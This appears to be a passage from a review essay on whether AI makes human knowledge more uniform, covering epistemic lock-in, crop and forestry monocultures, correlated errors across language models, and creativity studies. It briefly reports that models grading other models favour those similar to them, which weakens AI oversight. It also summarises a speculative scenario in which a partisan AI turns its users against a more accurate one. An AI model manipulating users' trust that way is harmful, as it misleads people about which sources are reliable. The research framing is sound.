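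The other results were mixed. Over the whole period, the diversity of these ideas fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to lower diversity after an update, but only two results were statistically significant. They say they do not know why diversity dropped. People may have used the new versions for a narrower range of tasks, since a message shows what someone asked for and not necessarily what they believe. The findings justify the randomized experiments that Qiu and colleagues recommend, but they are weak evidence that lock-in has begun.

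### Forests and the people who know them

In *Monocultures of the Mind* (1993), the Indian physicist and activist Vandana Shiva argued that uniform planting and uniform knowledge together displace local practice. In her account, officials first overlook local knowledge or dismiss it as unscientific, then change the land so that the knowledge no longer applies.

Her main example is forestry in India. Villagers used forests for food, animal fodder and fertilizer. One list from Madhya Pradesh names 165 wild trees, shrubs and climbers that local tribes ate. After an 1865 law allowed the colonial government to take over forests, foresters managed them for timber and classed other saleable goods as "minor products". Children cannot learn which leaves are edible in a plantation where the plants no longer grow. Farmers who give up a local crop variety likewise lose the chance to use and pass on what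 they knew about growing it.

In Peterson's model, rare knowledge remains available to anyone willing to pay for it, at least at first. Shiva describes a deeper loss, in which the knowledge disappears along with the thing it was about. Her essay is a polemic and repeats a mistaken forecast that the forests of tropical Asia would be gone by 2000. But her point that practical knowledge depends on practice does not rely on that forecast.

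*Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) draws on the political scientist James Scott to compare AI with the scientific forestry that began in eighteenth-century Germany. Foresters planted timber trees in regular rows and cleared the undergrowth. Timber production rose, and other countries copied the method. Several generations passed before it became clear that the soil was deteriorating and the trees were more vulnerable to disease and storms. Schmer-Galunder sees a similar risk when AI developers pursue a few measurable goals and treat the culture of English-language text as universal. The delay is the most useful part of the comparison, because the first generation of AI users might see only the benefits.

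The foresters later reintroduced birds and insects, which was possible because these had survived elsewhere. Some lost knowledge can also be recovered, since anyone can repeat a forgotten experiment. Peterson cites the Roman recipe for concrete, which later builders lost. Researchers have since proposed explanations for the concrete's durability, but they had surviving Roman structures to study. Archives and seed banks can help restore only what people saved, and no experiment can bring back an unrecorded language. What we know of the early Christian teacher Basilides comes only from people who wrote against him.

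### Rival camps

In *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, Gooen (2025) imagines people separating into camps instead of converging. The scenario, which Gooen labels "speculative fiction", starts in 2028. Trump's supporters, the far left and people in the middle each have their own AI system. Another system is more accurate, but it is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and the system Trump's supporters use is very good at making them distrust the more accurate one.

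At first, the accurate system wins bets against its rivals. The rivals then agree with it about near-term facts that anyone can check, and move their other claims to questions that no bet can settle. The camps compete for people who have not yet chosen a system, because they are easier to persuade than committed believers. Eventually most people are permanently attached to one system.

Several worldviews survive in this scenario, but rare knowledge may be no safer. A political camp has a reason to preserve the beliefs that hold it together, but not an old way of storing grain. Outsiders may know that the camp's members are wrong but be unable to persuade them. Similarly, Qiu and colleagues argue that tailoring models to individual users would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Most people currently use the same few general-purpose assistants, which fits Gooen's forecast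 poorly, but that could change if companies found that users preferred an assistant that took their side.

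## The view that convergence is mostly harmless or useful

People who hold this view accept that AI makes answers more alike, but they think much of the variety it removes was error or inconsistency. They also think people got many of their beliefs from shared sources long before chatbots.

### Agreement that comes from being right

There are usually more ways to be wrong than to be right, so people who become better informed tend to agree more, even if they never consult each other. Suppose 1,000 people each say which of five possible causes explains a patient's rash. At first, 40% are right and 15% choose each of the four wrong answers. Two people picked at random then agree 25% of the time (0.4² + 4 × 0.15²). If each person instead follows a separate adviser who is right 90% of the time and whose mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers, two people will agree 81% of the time.

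| | People who are right | Two people agree | Most common answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advisers | 40% | 25% | Almost always |
| 1,000 separate advisers | 90% | 81% | Almost always |
| One shared model, equally accurate | 90% on average | 100% | 90% of the time |

Between the first row and the second, 500 more people know the right answer and nobody has copied anyone, but someone who measured only agreement would see diversity collapse. Greater accuracy can't explain the further rise in agreement from 81% to 100%, which comes from sharing a source. Sharing a model also removes the differing answers that a vote could compare. At the start, a count would have found about 400 votes for the right answer and 150 for each of the others.

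The loss from convergence depends on the original errors having been scattered across different wrong answers. If the 60% who were wrong had all believed the same myth, the most common answer would have been wrong from the start. A shared model that is right 90% of the time would then be more accurate than both the typical person and the group. The argument from accuracy is therefore strongest where many people already share a misconception.

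This argument is harder to apply to real models, because someone has to decide how much agreement accuracy alone would produce. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) found that estimated excess agreement can virtually disappear depending on the analyst's choices. The argument is also of little help with questions that have several good answers, or none that is simply correct.

### Better code and blander reviews

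*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) compares what models write with the kind of human writing they probably learned from. It covers two tasks, one with right answers and one without.

For the first task, Wu and colleagues took 100 easy problems from a programming competition site and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, both now several generations old, solve each one many times. The models' solutions were more than twice as likely to be correct as the average human submission, and they tended to run faster and use less memory. Among correct solutions, the models' used a narrower range of algorithms than the humans'. A plagiarism detector found no similarity among the human solutions to any problem but a great deal among the models' solutions.

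Most users would gladly give up that variety, since a slow or broken program is no use to them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge, however, that companies with similar code may share the same security holes. A single attack could then work on all of them until somebody wrote a patch, although the same patch could fix them all.

The second task was to review 742 books, each with ten human reviews on the website Goodreads. A program scored every review from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The human reviews averaged above 0.95 for only 2.8% of the books, while the reviews GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in response to a simple request averaged above 0.95 for every book. This is a loss even if each review is well written, because readers can't use reviews to choose a book if all of them are favourable.

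The same stage of training may explain both results. Before Meta tuned its open model Llama 2 on human preferences, the model gave 5.9% of the books an average above 0.95. After tuning, it gave 82.1% of them an average that high. Asking the tuned model to write as a particular person lowered the share to 58.1%, still far above the human figure. People prefer code that works and text that sounds positive, so a model trained to please them may learn to leave out both bugs and criticism. Wu and colleagues could not test this explanation on code, because the open models they had could not solve the problems.

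Restoring all the variety of the source material would be a poor remedy, since some of that material is toxic. The case that convergence is useful is strong for tasks like programming problems, where anyone can run the tests, but much weaker for opinions, where the people who rate answers during training may simply prefer agreeable ones.

### A shared score can help applicants

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that two firms can end up with worse employees if both use the same ranking. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extends the analysis to markets with many firms and also examines the effects on applicants, who care about which firm hires them.

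As in the two-firm model, firms cannot see an applicant's true value. Either all firms use the same noisy score, or each produces its own independent score that is equally noisy. Each firm makes an offer to everyone whose score is above its cutoff, and applicants take the offer they like best. The cutoffs settle at the level that fills the available jobs. Because the number of jobs is fixed, a shared score changes which applicants end up unemployed but doesn't increase how many.

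In one of Peng and Garg's simulations, 25 firms together have jobs for half of the applicants. An applicant's true value is their percentile, from 0 to 100, and a score can be wrong by up to 50 points in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. Applicants' preferences among firms are random. With these settings, the hiring bar works out to 50 if the firms share a score and about 96 if they use separate scores.

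| Applicant's true percentile | Gets a job, shared score | Gets a job, separate scores | Gets first choice, shared score | Gets first choice, separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30th | 30% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| 70th | 70% | 99.9% | 70% | 24% |
| 90th | 90% | Almost 100% | 90% | 44% |

With a shared score, anyone who meets one firm's threshold meets every firm's and can pick their favourite. With separate scores, an applicant has 25 chances to meet a much higher threshold but usually has to accept a less attractive offer. For an applicant at the 70th percentile, the shared score nearly triples the chance of getting the best job but raises the chance of getting no job from about one in a thousand to three in ten.

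Firms hire worse people with a shared score. Their average hire is at the 67th percentile, compared with the 75th when scores are separate, which is almost as good as if firms could see everyone's true value. With 25 separate scores, nearly everyone gets at least one very lucky one, so luck cancels out and merit decides who scores high enough to be hired. Peng and Garg prove that with enough firms the result approaches perfection however noisy each score is, provided that very large errors are rare enough. Separate scores can therefore lead to better hires than a considerably more accurate shared score.

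That advantage shrinks if some people can apply to more firms than others. Each extra application gives an applicant another chance at a high score when firms score separately, but makes no difference when every firm sees the same score. American students who sent 15 or more applications through the Common App, a shared college application form, in 2021–22 were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school, so a shared score could remove one advantage of being rich. A shared score could also spread a bias against some group to every college, a risk the model does not cover.

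Applicants gain in this model because a shared score helps match them to firms. People asking a chatbot factual questions do not get that benefit. The firms' loss applies better to chatbots, since it comes from discarding independent judgments.

### When equally good models disagree

Two risk-assessment models that are each right 90% of the time could disagree about as many as one defendant in five. Release for those defendants would depend on which model the court happened to buy. Researchers call this disagreement between similarly accurate models predictive multiplicity, and some of them regard it as an injustice that a single standard model would avoid.

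*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) used eight datasets to search for models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the best available. Depending on the dataset, between 4% and 53% of people received a different prediction from at least one such model. Some groups could also be affected more than others. In data on violent reoffending, the share was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people.

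In theory, the disagreement could be even worse. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) points out that models can treat groups equally and still disagree about individuals. If each model is wrong about a different 10% of people, eleven models are more than enough to give everyone conflicting predictions. The errors of real models overlap much more than that. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the number of good models matters less than how much their predictions overlap, and that the problem may be far milder than the worst case.

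Two hospitals with equally good software may treat identical patients differently. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that models with more capacity disagreed less when the extra capacity made them more accurate, which fits the argument from accuracy. Its other remedy was to combine several models and withhold a prediction when they disagreed too much. This made the predictions more consistent and more accurate, but it requires several models to compare.

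If every hospital bought the same model, identical patients would get identical treatment, which has some value. But some diagnoses would still be doubtful, and nobody would see which ones, because a patient whom another equally good model would have diagnosed differently would get the same questionable diagnosis everywhere.

Complaints about multiplicity and monoculture cannot both be fully right about the same set of models. Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 language models in *Monoculture or Multiplicity* and found something in between, with real similarity among the models and some variety when the wording of the prompt changed. Having many models may also not help the people who most need a second opinion. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Allocation Multiplicity* that structural biases can lead all the equally good models to rate the same qualified people as risky. That weakens the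 case for variety, but it also means that buying from different companies might not protect anyone from a shared error.

### People were never independent

Pupils across a country already learn from the same textbooks, newspapers on several continents print the same news agency's report, and people who type the same words into a search engine see many of the same pages. Warnings about AI often overlook this and compare AI with a world in which everyone thinks for themselves. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* places AI models in the history of shared sources, along with libraries, newspapers and internet search. Printing helped new ideas spread quickly in the eighteenth century and so contributed to the Enlightenment. Giving many people the same text can therefore also give them something new to argue about.

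This is a fair correction, although the human forecasters in Spiro's comparison were much less correlated than the models. Older sources also standardized groups of people in different ways. Students in Lyon and Osaka used different textbooks, but now they may both ask ChatGPT.

Variety may also recover. In September 2026 *Nature* reported on scientists' fears that AI is homogenizing culture and thought. 刘's (2026) account of the report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* ("Is AI making culture and cognition more homogeneous?"), includes a more hopeful view from the cognitive anthropologist Alberto Acerbi. He argued that globalization has reduced variety by some large-scale measures, such as the number of languages, while new small-scale cultures have kept appearing. 刘 adds that people want to be distinctive, and that a growing number now avoid words and sentence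 patterns that might look machine-made.

Some evidence suggests that AI changes style more than substance. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, found that when models polished people's texts, the core content survived but differences in writing complexity shrank by 21–50%. Some of this convergence may even be useful. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) suggests that shared assistance can make each writer easier to understand even as language across the population becomes less varied. But style also carries information, including signs that help clinicians recognize mental illness.

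The argument from resilience is stronger for style than for factual beliefs. People may change how they write if they notice that everyone sounds the same, but few would give up a belief about a medicine because many other people held it. New online subcultures also don't bring back languages that have died.

Even in creative work, renewal depends on how people use the tools. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) reports that AI's champions reply that every new technology has prompted fears of cultural decline and that humans will always make the final creative decisions. It adds that these humans often choose among options an AI generated. Ghafouri concludes that AI's output can feed innovation if people question it and recombine it with other material, but will make their work more alike if they simply accept it. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard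 Against AI Substitution*, likewise distinguish people who use AI to complement their own work from those who use it as a substitute. They warn of a possible "cultural collapse" in which reliance on AI reduces human variation and slows the build-up of new ideas. Acerbi's historical evidence comes from a time when people had to produce new variety themselves, so it can't show which kind of user will be more common.

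### Why farmers chose uniform crops

Farmers had good reasons to plant the uniform varieties that later worried people. Curry (2023) recounts in *Breeding confusion* that most American maize in the early twentieth century grew from mixed populations that pollinated freely. Breeders could make a line uniform by fertilizing plants with their own pollen or that of their siblings, but this weakened the plants and eventually reduced yields, so uniformity alone was no benefit.

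The geneticist George Shull observed that crossing two inbred lines usually produced offspring more vigorous than either parent. However, the parents yielded so little seed that the hybrid seed would have been too expensive to sell. In the 1910s Donald Jones solved this problem by proposing to cross line A with line B and line C with line D, then cross the two vigorous hybrids to produce seed for farmers. Seed saved from the harvest did not perform as well, so farmers had to buy new seed every year. They were willing to because the larger harvest more than covered the price.

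By the end of the 1930s, hybrids made up nearly all the maize in the Corn Belt, the main growing region, and by 1960 they made up nearly all of it nationwide. Yields per acre more than doubled over the same period, and breeding accounts for about half of the increase. A larger harvest lowers the cost of each bushel unless the cost of farming an acre rises just as fast. Curry notes that seed companies promoted hybrids vigorously and that farm policy favoured them, so yield was not the only reason they spread. But farmers mostly avoided hybrids where the economics were worse. Wheat normally pollinates itself, which makes hybrid seed hard to produce commercially, and in the 2010s hybrids covered only about 0.2% of the world's wheat land.

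These figures give a rough idea of how much risk the extra yield could justify. If an acre that once produced 100 bushels now produces 200, and breeding accounts for half the increase, the same acre would produce about 150 without it. A farmer growing the improved crop could lose every fourth harvest completely and still average 150 bushels. The blight of 1970 destroyed far less than a whole harvest, which is one reason some people think its lesson has been exaggerated. But a good average doesn't help a family that has to eat in the year the crop fails, and if all its neighbours have planted the same variety, they will have no grain to sell.

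## Whether different models make the same mistakes

All three views depend on whether different AI models make different mistakes. If they make the same mistakes, someone who checks a wrong answer with a second model will become more confident in it. Researchers have repeatedly found that models share errors more often than expected by chance, but they disagree about how to calculate the expected rate.

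### Picking the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used results from two public leaderboards that score models on multiple-choice questions. One, run by the AI company Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford's HELM, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers looked only at the questions both got wrong, because two good models agree on most questions by being right.

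Each question on Helm has three wrong options, so two models that both erred at random would pick the same one a third of the time. When both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance, and every pair was above the chance rate.

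More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. On Helm, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher for a pair of models from the same company. It was more than 13 points higher when both models' accuracy was one standard deviation above average rather than average. A company's name can also be a poor guide to how distinct its model is. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

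The same study had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs. Measured against human ratings, the errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. However, Gorecki and Hardt found in 2025 that their 50 models rarely all rejected the same person on six prediction tasks. Both results can be right, because each simulated firm turned away three-quarters of applicants, some of whom probably suited none of the jobs.

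The chance rates in this study assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. If one of three wrong options drew 70% of the wrong answers and the others 15% each, two unconnected models would pick the same wrong option 53.5% of the time when both were wrong, not far below the 60% on Helm. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth than others, and that better models may choose those more often.

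### Adjusting for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that covers every question, including those that only one model gets wrong. They call it CAPA, for "chance adjusted probabilistic agreement", and define it as

(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree.

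A model gives each option a probability. To find the observed agreement on a question, Goel and colleagues multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the results. This is the chance that the two would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. They then average over all questions. For chance agreement, let a and b be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer. With four options per question, it is

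ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/3

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on about 81% of questions by chance. If they agreed on 90%, their score would be about 0.46.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubted that difficulty explained the trend.

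Shared errors make it harder for one model to check another. When Goel and colleagues used nine models to grade other models' answers, the graders gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated weaker models, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer.

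### Unrelated models can fail together

Adjusting for accuracy is not enough if some questions are harder than others. Suppose a test has 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones, and two models have nothing in common. Each has a 90% chance of getting an easy question right and a 10% chance with a hard one, so each gets about half the test right.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test | Predicted from accuracy alone |
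|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 1% | 41% | 25% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 81% | 41% | 25% |
| One right, one wrong | 18% | 18% | 18% | 50% |

An analyst who knew only the models' overall accuracy would expect them to be right together or wrong together on half of the questions. They agree in this way on 82%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.64. The excess agreement comes entirely from the mix of easy and hard questions, although it looks like strong evidence of a shared flaw. If the analyst calculated the expected agreement separately for easy and hard questions, it would also be 82%.

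Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical systems safer through N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system follows the majority. Supporters of the method assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately. They ran every program on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed on the same test case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if failures were independent.

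Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* of misdescribing it. But there was already a theory that could account for such a result. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modelled programs whose authors work independently but find some inputs harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. Two programs both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

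(mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The usual calculation for independent programs includes only the first term. The second term is zero only if every input is equally hard. In the two-model example, θ is 0.1 for easy questions and 0.9 for hard ones, so its mean is 0.5 and its variance is 0.16. The formula gives 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, which matches the 41% in the table.

The old question has become practical again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes, AI has made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with many versions of the same one. If the same parts of a task are difficult for the models that write them, extra versions will add less safety than their number suggests.

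### How much agreement is left

Jo, Garg and Raghavan applied this reasoning to the two leaderboards in 2026. (Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues.) They used item response theory, a method that exam designers use to separate the ability of students from the difficulty of questions. It sets the probability that a model gets a question right at

Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability (not Eckhardt and Lee's probability of failure), d is how easy the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. A model with θ = 0 has an 84% chance of answering an easy question (d = 1) correctly and a 16% chance of answering a hard one (d = −1) correctly.

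After estimating these values, Jo and colleagues checked whether pairs of models still succeeded and failed together more often than the formula predicted. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so their baseline also allows for some wrong options being more tempting than others. The models appeared highly correlated, as in the earlier studies, when every item was given the same difficulty. Once difficulty could vary, the excess agreement shrank greatly on both leaderboards and became slightly negative for some pairs.

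This would be good news for anyone who wants a second opinion from another model, but Jo and colleagues had no list of hard questions, so they inferred difficulty from the models' own results. If all the models get certain questions wrong because they share a blind spot, those questions will look hard.

If an analyst tests only ten copies of one model that gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, all the copies will answer the same 800 correctly and miss the same 200. Question difficulty can then explain all their agreement, so the analyst finds no excess agreement. Suppose the analyst adds ten unrelated models that are also right 80% of the time but make independent mistakes. About eight of these will correctly answer any given question that the copies miss, so the question no longer looks impossible. Based on the success rates of all 20 models on each question, two models should be right or wrong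 together about 77% of the time. Two copies still are 100% of the time, so the analyst can now detect that they are alike.

Jo and colleagues found this pattern in real data. When they analysed only OpenAI's models from Helm, the models seemed nearly independent, although they probably share much of their design and training data. Their similarity emerged as the researchers added models from other companies. Likewise, 40 programs that all used one method to predict people's incomes seemed unrelated until the analysis included programs that used other methods.

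Jo and colleagues proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement, so more elaborate statistics cannot settle the matter alone. They therefore looked for other signs of monoculture. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they found that models clustered more by developer than by the subjects they were good at, and concluded that some real monoculture exists there. They reached no conclusion about Helm, where models differed mainly in overall ability. This could mean that the models err independently or that the leaderboard contains too little variety to show otherwise.

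When two assistants give someone the same wrong answer, the cause determines what could help, even though the harm is the same. If the question is hard for everyone, a third model or a human adviser will probably get it wrong too, and people made the same mistake before they had chatbots. If it is hard only for models, a source that learned in a different way could expose the error.

### Tests on newer models

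The leaderboards used by Kim and Goel mostly contain models from 2024 or earlier. In September 2026, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim's *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested three newer models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, by asking which response was better in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

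Hossain and colleagues also used the results of smaller open models to estimate how hard each question was, then adjusted the correlations among six leading models (these three and three versions of Gemini) for difficulty. The average correlation barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. On a second set of questions it fell from 0.42 to 0.38. These results seem to rule out difficulty as the main explanation, but the smaller models may be a poor gauge of what leading models find hard. The correlation between a leading model's errors and a smaller model's was only 0.07, so the two groups mostly struggled with different questions.

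Mistakes in the answer key could also produce much of the correlation. Suppose three independent models each judge 95% of pairs correctly, but the key is wrong for 3% of pairs. On those pairs, all three models' answers will usually differ from the key, and the models' measured errors will have a correlation of about 0.33. As models improve, mistakes in the key may account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

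The same doubt applies to a result in Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* All 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. The problems come from school competitions and the best models should be able to solve them, so errors in the answer key or overly strict automatic marking may explain some of these failures.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for tempting wrong answers. They gave 38 models ten sets of questions and, for each pair, used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would match. Pairs still shared wrong answers more than expected, scoring about 0.14 on average on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. However, the baseline uses each model's overall error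 rate, so it doesn't account for models failing together on hard questions. The two unrelated models in the earlier example would score about 0.22 on this scale if they chose the same wrong answer in half their joint failures.

Questions with numerical answers give better evidence because they also show the direction of each error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, November 2026) reports on 15 open models that answered 529 questions about quantities people can only estimate. All 15 tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this trend, the errors of two models still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69, meaning that the models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions.

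Difficulty alone does not predict errors in the same direction. A hard question makes independent guesses worse, but some should be too high and others too low. A faulty answer key would make them all appear wrong in the same direction, but Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged only 5.5% of answers as possibly wrong, and removing those questions made little difference. The shared direction is the strongest evidence that models have something in common beyond the difficulty of the questions, although the models were fairly small and the questions may mislead people in the same way. Spiro also found errors in the same direction among larger models' forecasts.

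Minority knowledge may be especially prone to shared error. For the June 2026 paper *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about 300 of the world's writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them. If their errors were independent and equally likely on every question, each model would have to be wrong about 49% of the time to produce that many shared errors, which is barely better than guessing at random. Obscure scripts are harder than familiar ones, which could again explain part of the overlap. But a user who asks about an obscure script is unlikely to know anyone who can correct the answer.

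### Looking for a common cause

In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which predicts that systems that share parts, such as training data or an underlying model, tend to produce the same outcomes. Kim and colleagues found some support for it in the Hugging Face data, where pairs of models with the same basic architecture chose the same wrong answer about 8 percentage points more often.

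But the parts outsiders know about explain only a little. Among 15 models Chen tested on a mix of subjects, errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a company's family of models and 0.46 between families. On harder questions the averages were closer, at 0.40 and 0.38. Hossain and colleagues found no advantage in switching companies. The average correlation was 0.40 among three Gemini models and 0.42 among leading models from different companies. The hypothesis could still be right if the parts that matter are ones outsiders can't inspect, above all the training data.

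Tuning may also cause models to make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues gave three small models extra training to prefer better responses and found that the average correlation of their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. This is evidence against preference training being enough on its own to cause shared errors, although companies tune their models on a far larger scale.

Models with little in common may also come to make the same mistakes as they stop making careless ones. A weak model makes mistakes for many reasons peculiar to itself, while a strong one may do so mainly where the written record is misleading or the answer key is wrong, and other strong models will make mistakes there too. This would explain why models' accuracy predicts shared errors so much better than whether the same company built them. It would also mean that companies could not avoid the problem merely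 by building their models separately.

### The same ideas in different words

Most requests to chatbots have no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues argued that models give strikingly similar responses even to open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected that the earlier paper compared these responses with responses to unrelated requests. Any two texts about time will resemble each other more than a text about time resembles a recipe. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the published evidence did not establish a hivemind, but left open whether one exists.

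Comparing models with people avoids this problem if both answer the same questions. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (October 2026) compared 23 models with people in 13 languages and found that the models' answers were more alike than the people's in every language. However, it had only about 90 human answers per language, compared with roughly 34,500 from models.

In November 2026, Qiu, Hu and colleagues separated what models write from how they write it in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. They gave 18 models the same 279 requests, collected at least 30 answers to each request from each model, and compared the answers on 25 measures. They scored similarity on a scale where 1 means two models' answers differ no more than two answers from the same model, and 0 means they differ as much as answers picked at random from the whole collection. They also tracked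 how the differences between models changed from 2024 to 2026 in five families of open models.

| Feature of the answers | Similarity between models | Change in difference between models, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning | 0.91 | −10% |
| Content, sentence by sentence | 0.81 | +10% |
| Exact wording | 0.34 | +1% |
| Opening phrases | 0.12 | +85% |
| Closing phrases | 0.10 | +169% |

Models tend to express similar ideas in different words. Whether their ideas are converging depends on the measure. The usual measure, which compares whole answers, suggests that they are. Comparing answers sentence by sentence suggests the opposite, and this method is closer to human judgments of meaning. Individual models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Qiu, Hu and colleagues used small models and requests in English, so the largest models may behave differently.

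Users could mistake differences in wording for independent opinions. Two assistants may give nearly the same content in response to a question, one with a cheerful opening and a list, the other in sober paragraphs. However, models that give similar answers do not necessarily make similar mistakes. Tieman and Markou found that the pairs of models whose open-ended answers were closest in meaning shared about as many errors on factual tests as the pairs whose answers were furthest apart. They did find fewer shared errors among pairs whose texts had less similar sequences of characters, as measured by a compression program.

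### What would settle the question

The most useful comparison still missing is between models and people. If experts and ordinary users answered the same questions as the models, researchers could estimate difficulty without relying on the models' failures. Questions that models miss and most experts get right would point to a flaw peculiar to models. If people made the same mistakes as often, replacing the models with human advisers would not help much. An independent reviewer would also have to check the answer key for every question that all the models missed.

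Finding out why models share errors requires a training experiment. A laboratory could split a large text dataset in two and train several models on each half, keeping everything else the same. If models trained on the same half shared many more errors than models trained on different halves, the shared data would be the cause. If the overlap were equally large in both cases, the cause would more likely be the models' design or the questions themselves. The test is affordable with small models, but the results might not apply to large ones.

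Researchers also need to say in advance which kinds of agreement they consider harmless. Jo and colleagues recommend choosing several reasonable baselines, testing a varied set of models and reporting whether the conclusion holds for each choice. Test questions should resemble the ones people ask, including requests for medical and legal advice, since the published tests are largely exam questions.

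The tests will need more questions as models improve. Two independent models that are each right 99% of the time would both fail on only about one question in 10,000, so a thousand-question test could not confirm that they were independent. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Such software has to fail so rarely that no practical amount of testing can show that separately written versions fail independently.

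## Whether the models' sameness spreads to people's work, decisions and beliefs

Mistakes shared by many models do harm on a large scale only if people adopt what the models produce. There is fairly good evidence that people do this in creative work and writing style, though the effect on creative work is small. For decisions, the best evidence comes from hiring software older than ChatGPT. Experiments show that AI can change opinions, but nobody has yet shown that ordinary use makes people's mistaken beliefs more alike.

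### Stories and ideas

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. About a third worked alone. The rest could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence story idea, either once or up to five times, and 88% of them asked at least once. They could not paste the idea into their story. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had received help.

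Access to five ideas raised ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness (how suitable and publishable a story was) by 9.0%. Nearly all of the gain went to people who had scored low on an earlier creativity test. But the stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser turned each story into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared it with the average of the other stories in its group. On a 100-point scale, similarity rose by 0.87 points for writers who could get one idea and by 0.72 for those who could get five. The scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so each increase was about a tenth of that range.

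Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better with the AI but readers end up with less variety. The two firms that choose the same hiring algorithm are in a similar position. The effect could be larger or smaller in real life. Everyone writing about the jungle got answers to one fixed request, whereas real users write their own requests, which should produce more variety. But the writers in the study had to compose every sentence themselves, and many real users do not, which could reduce variety.

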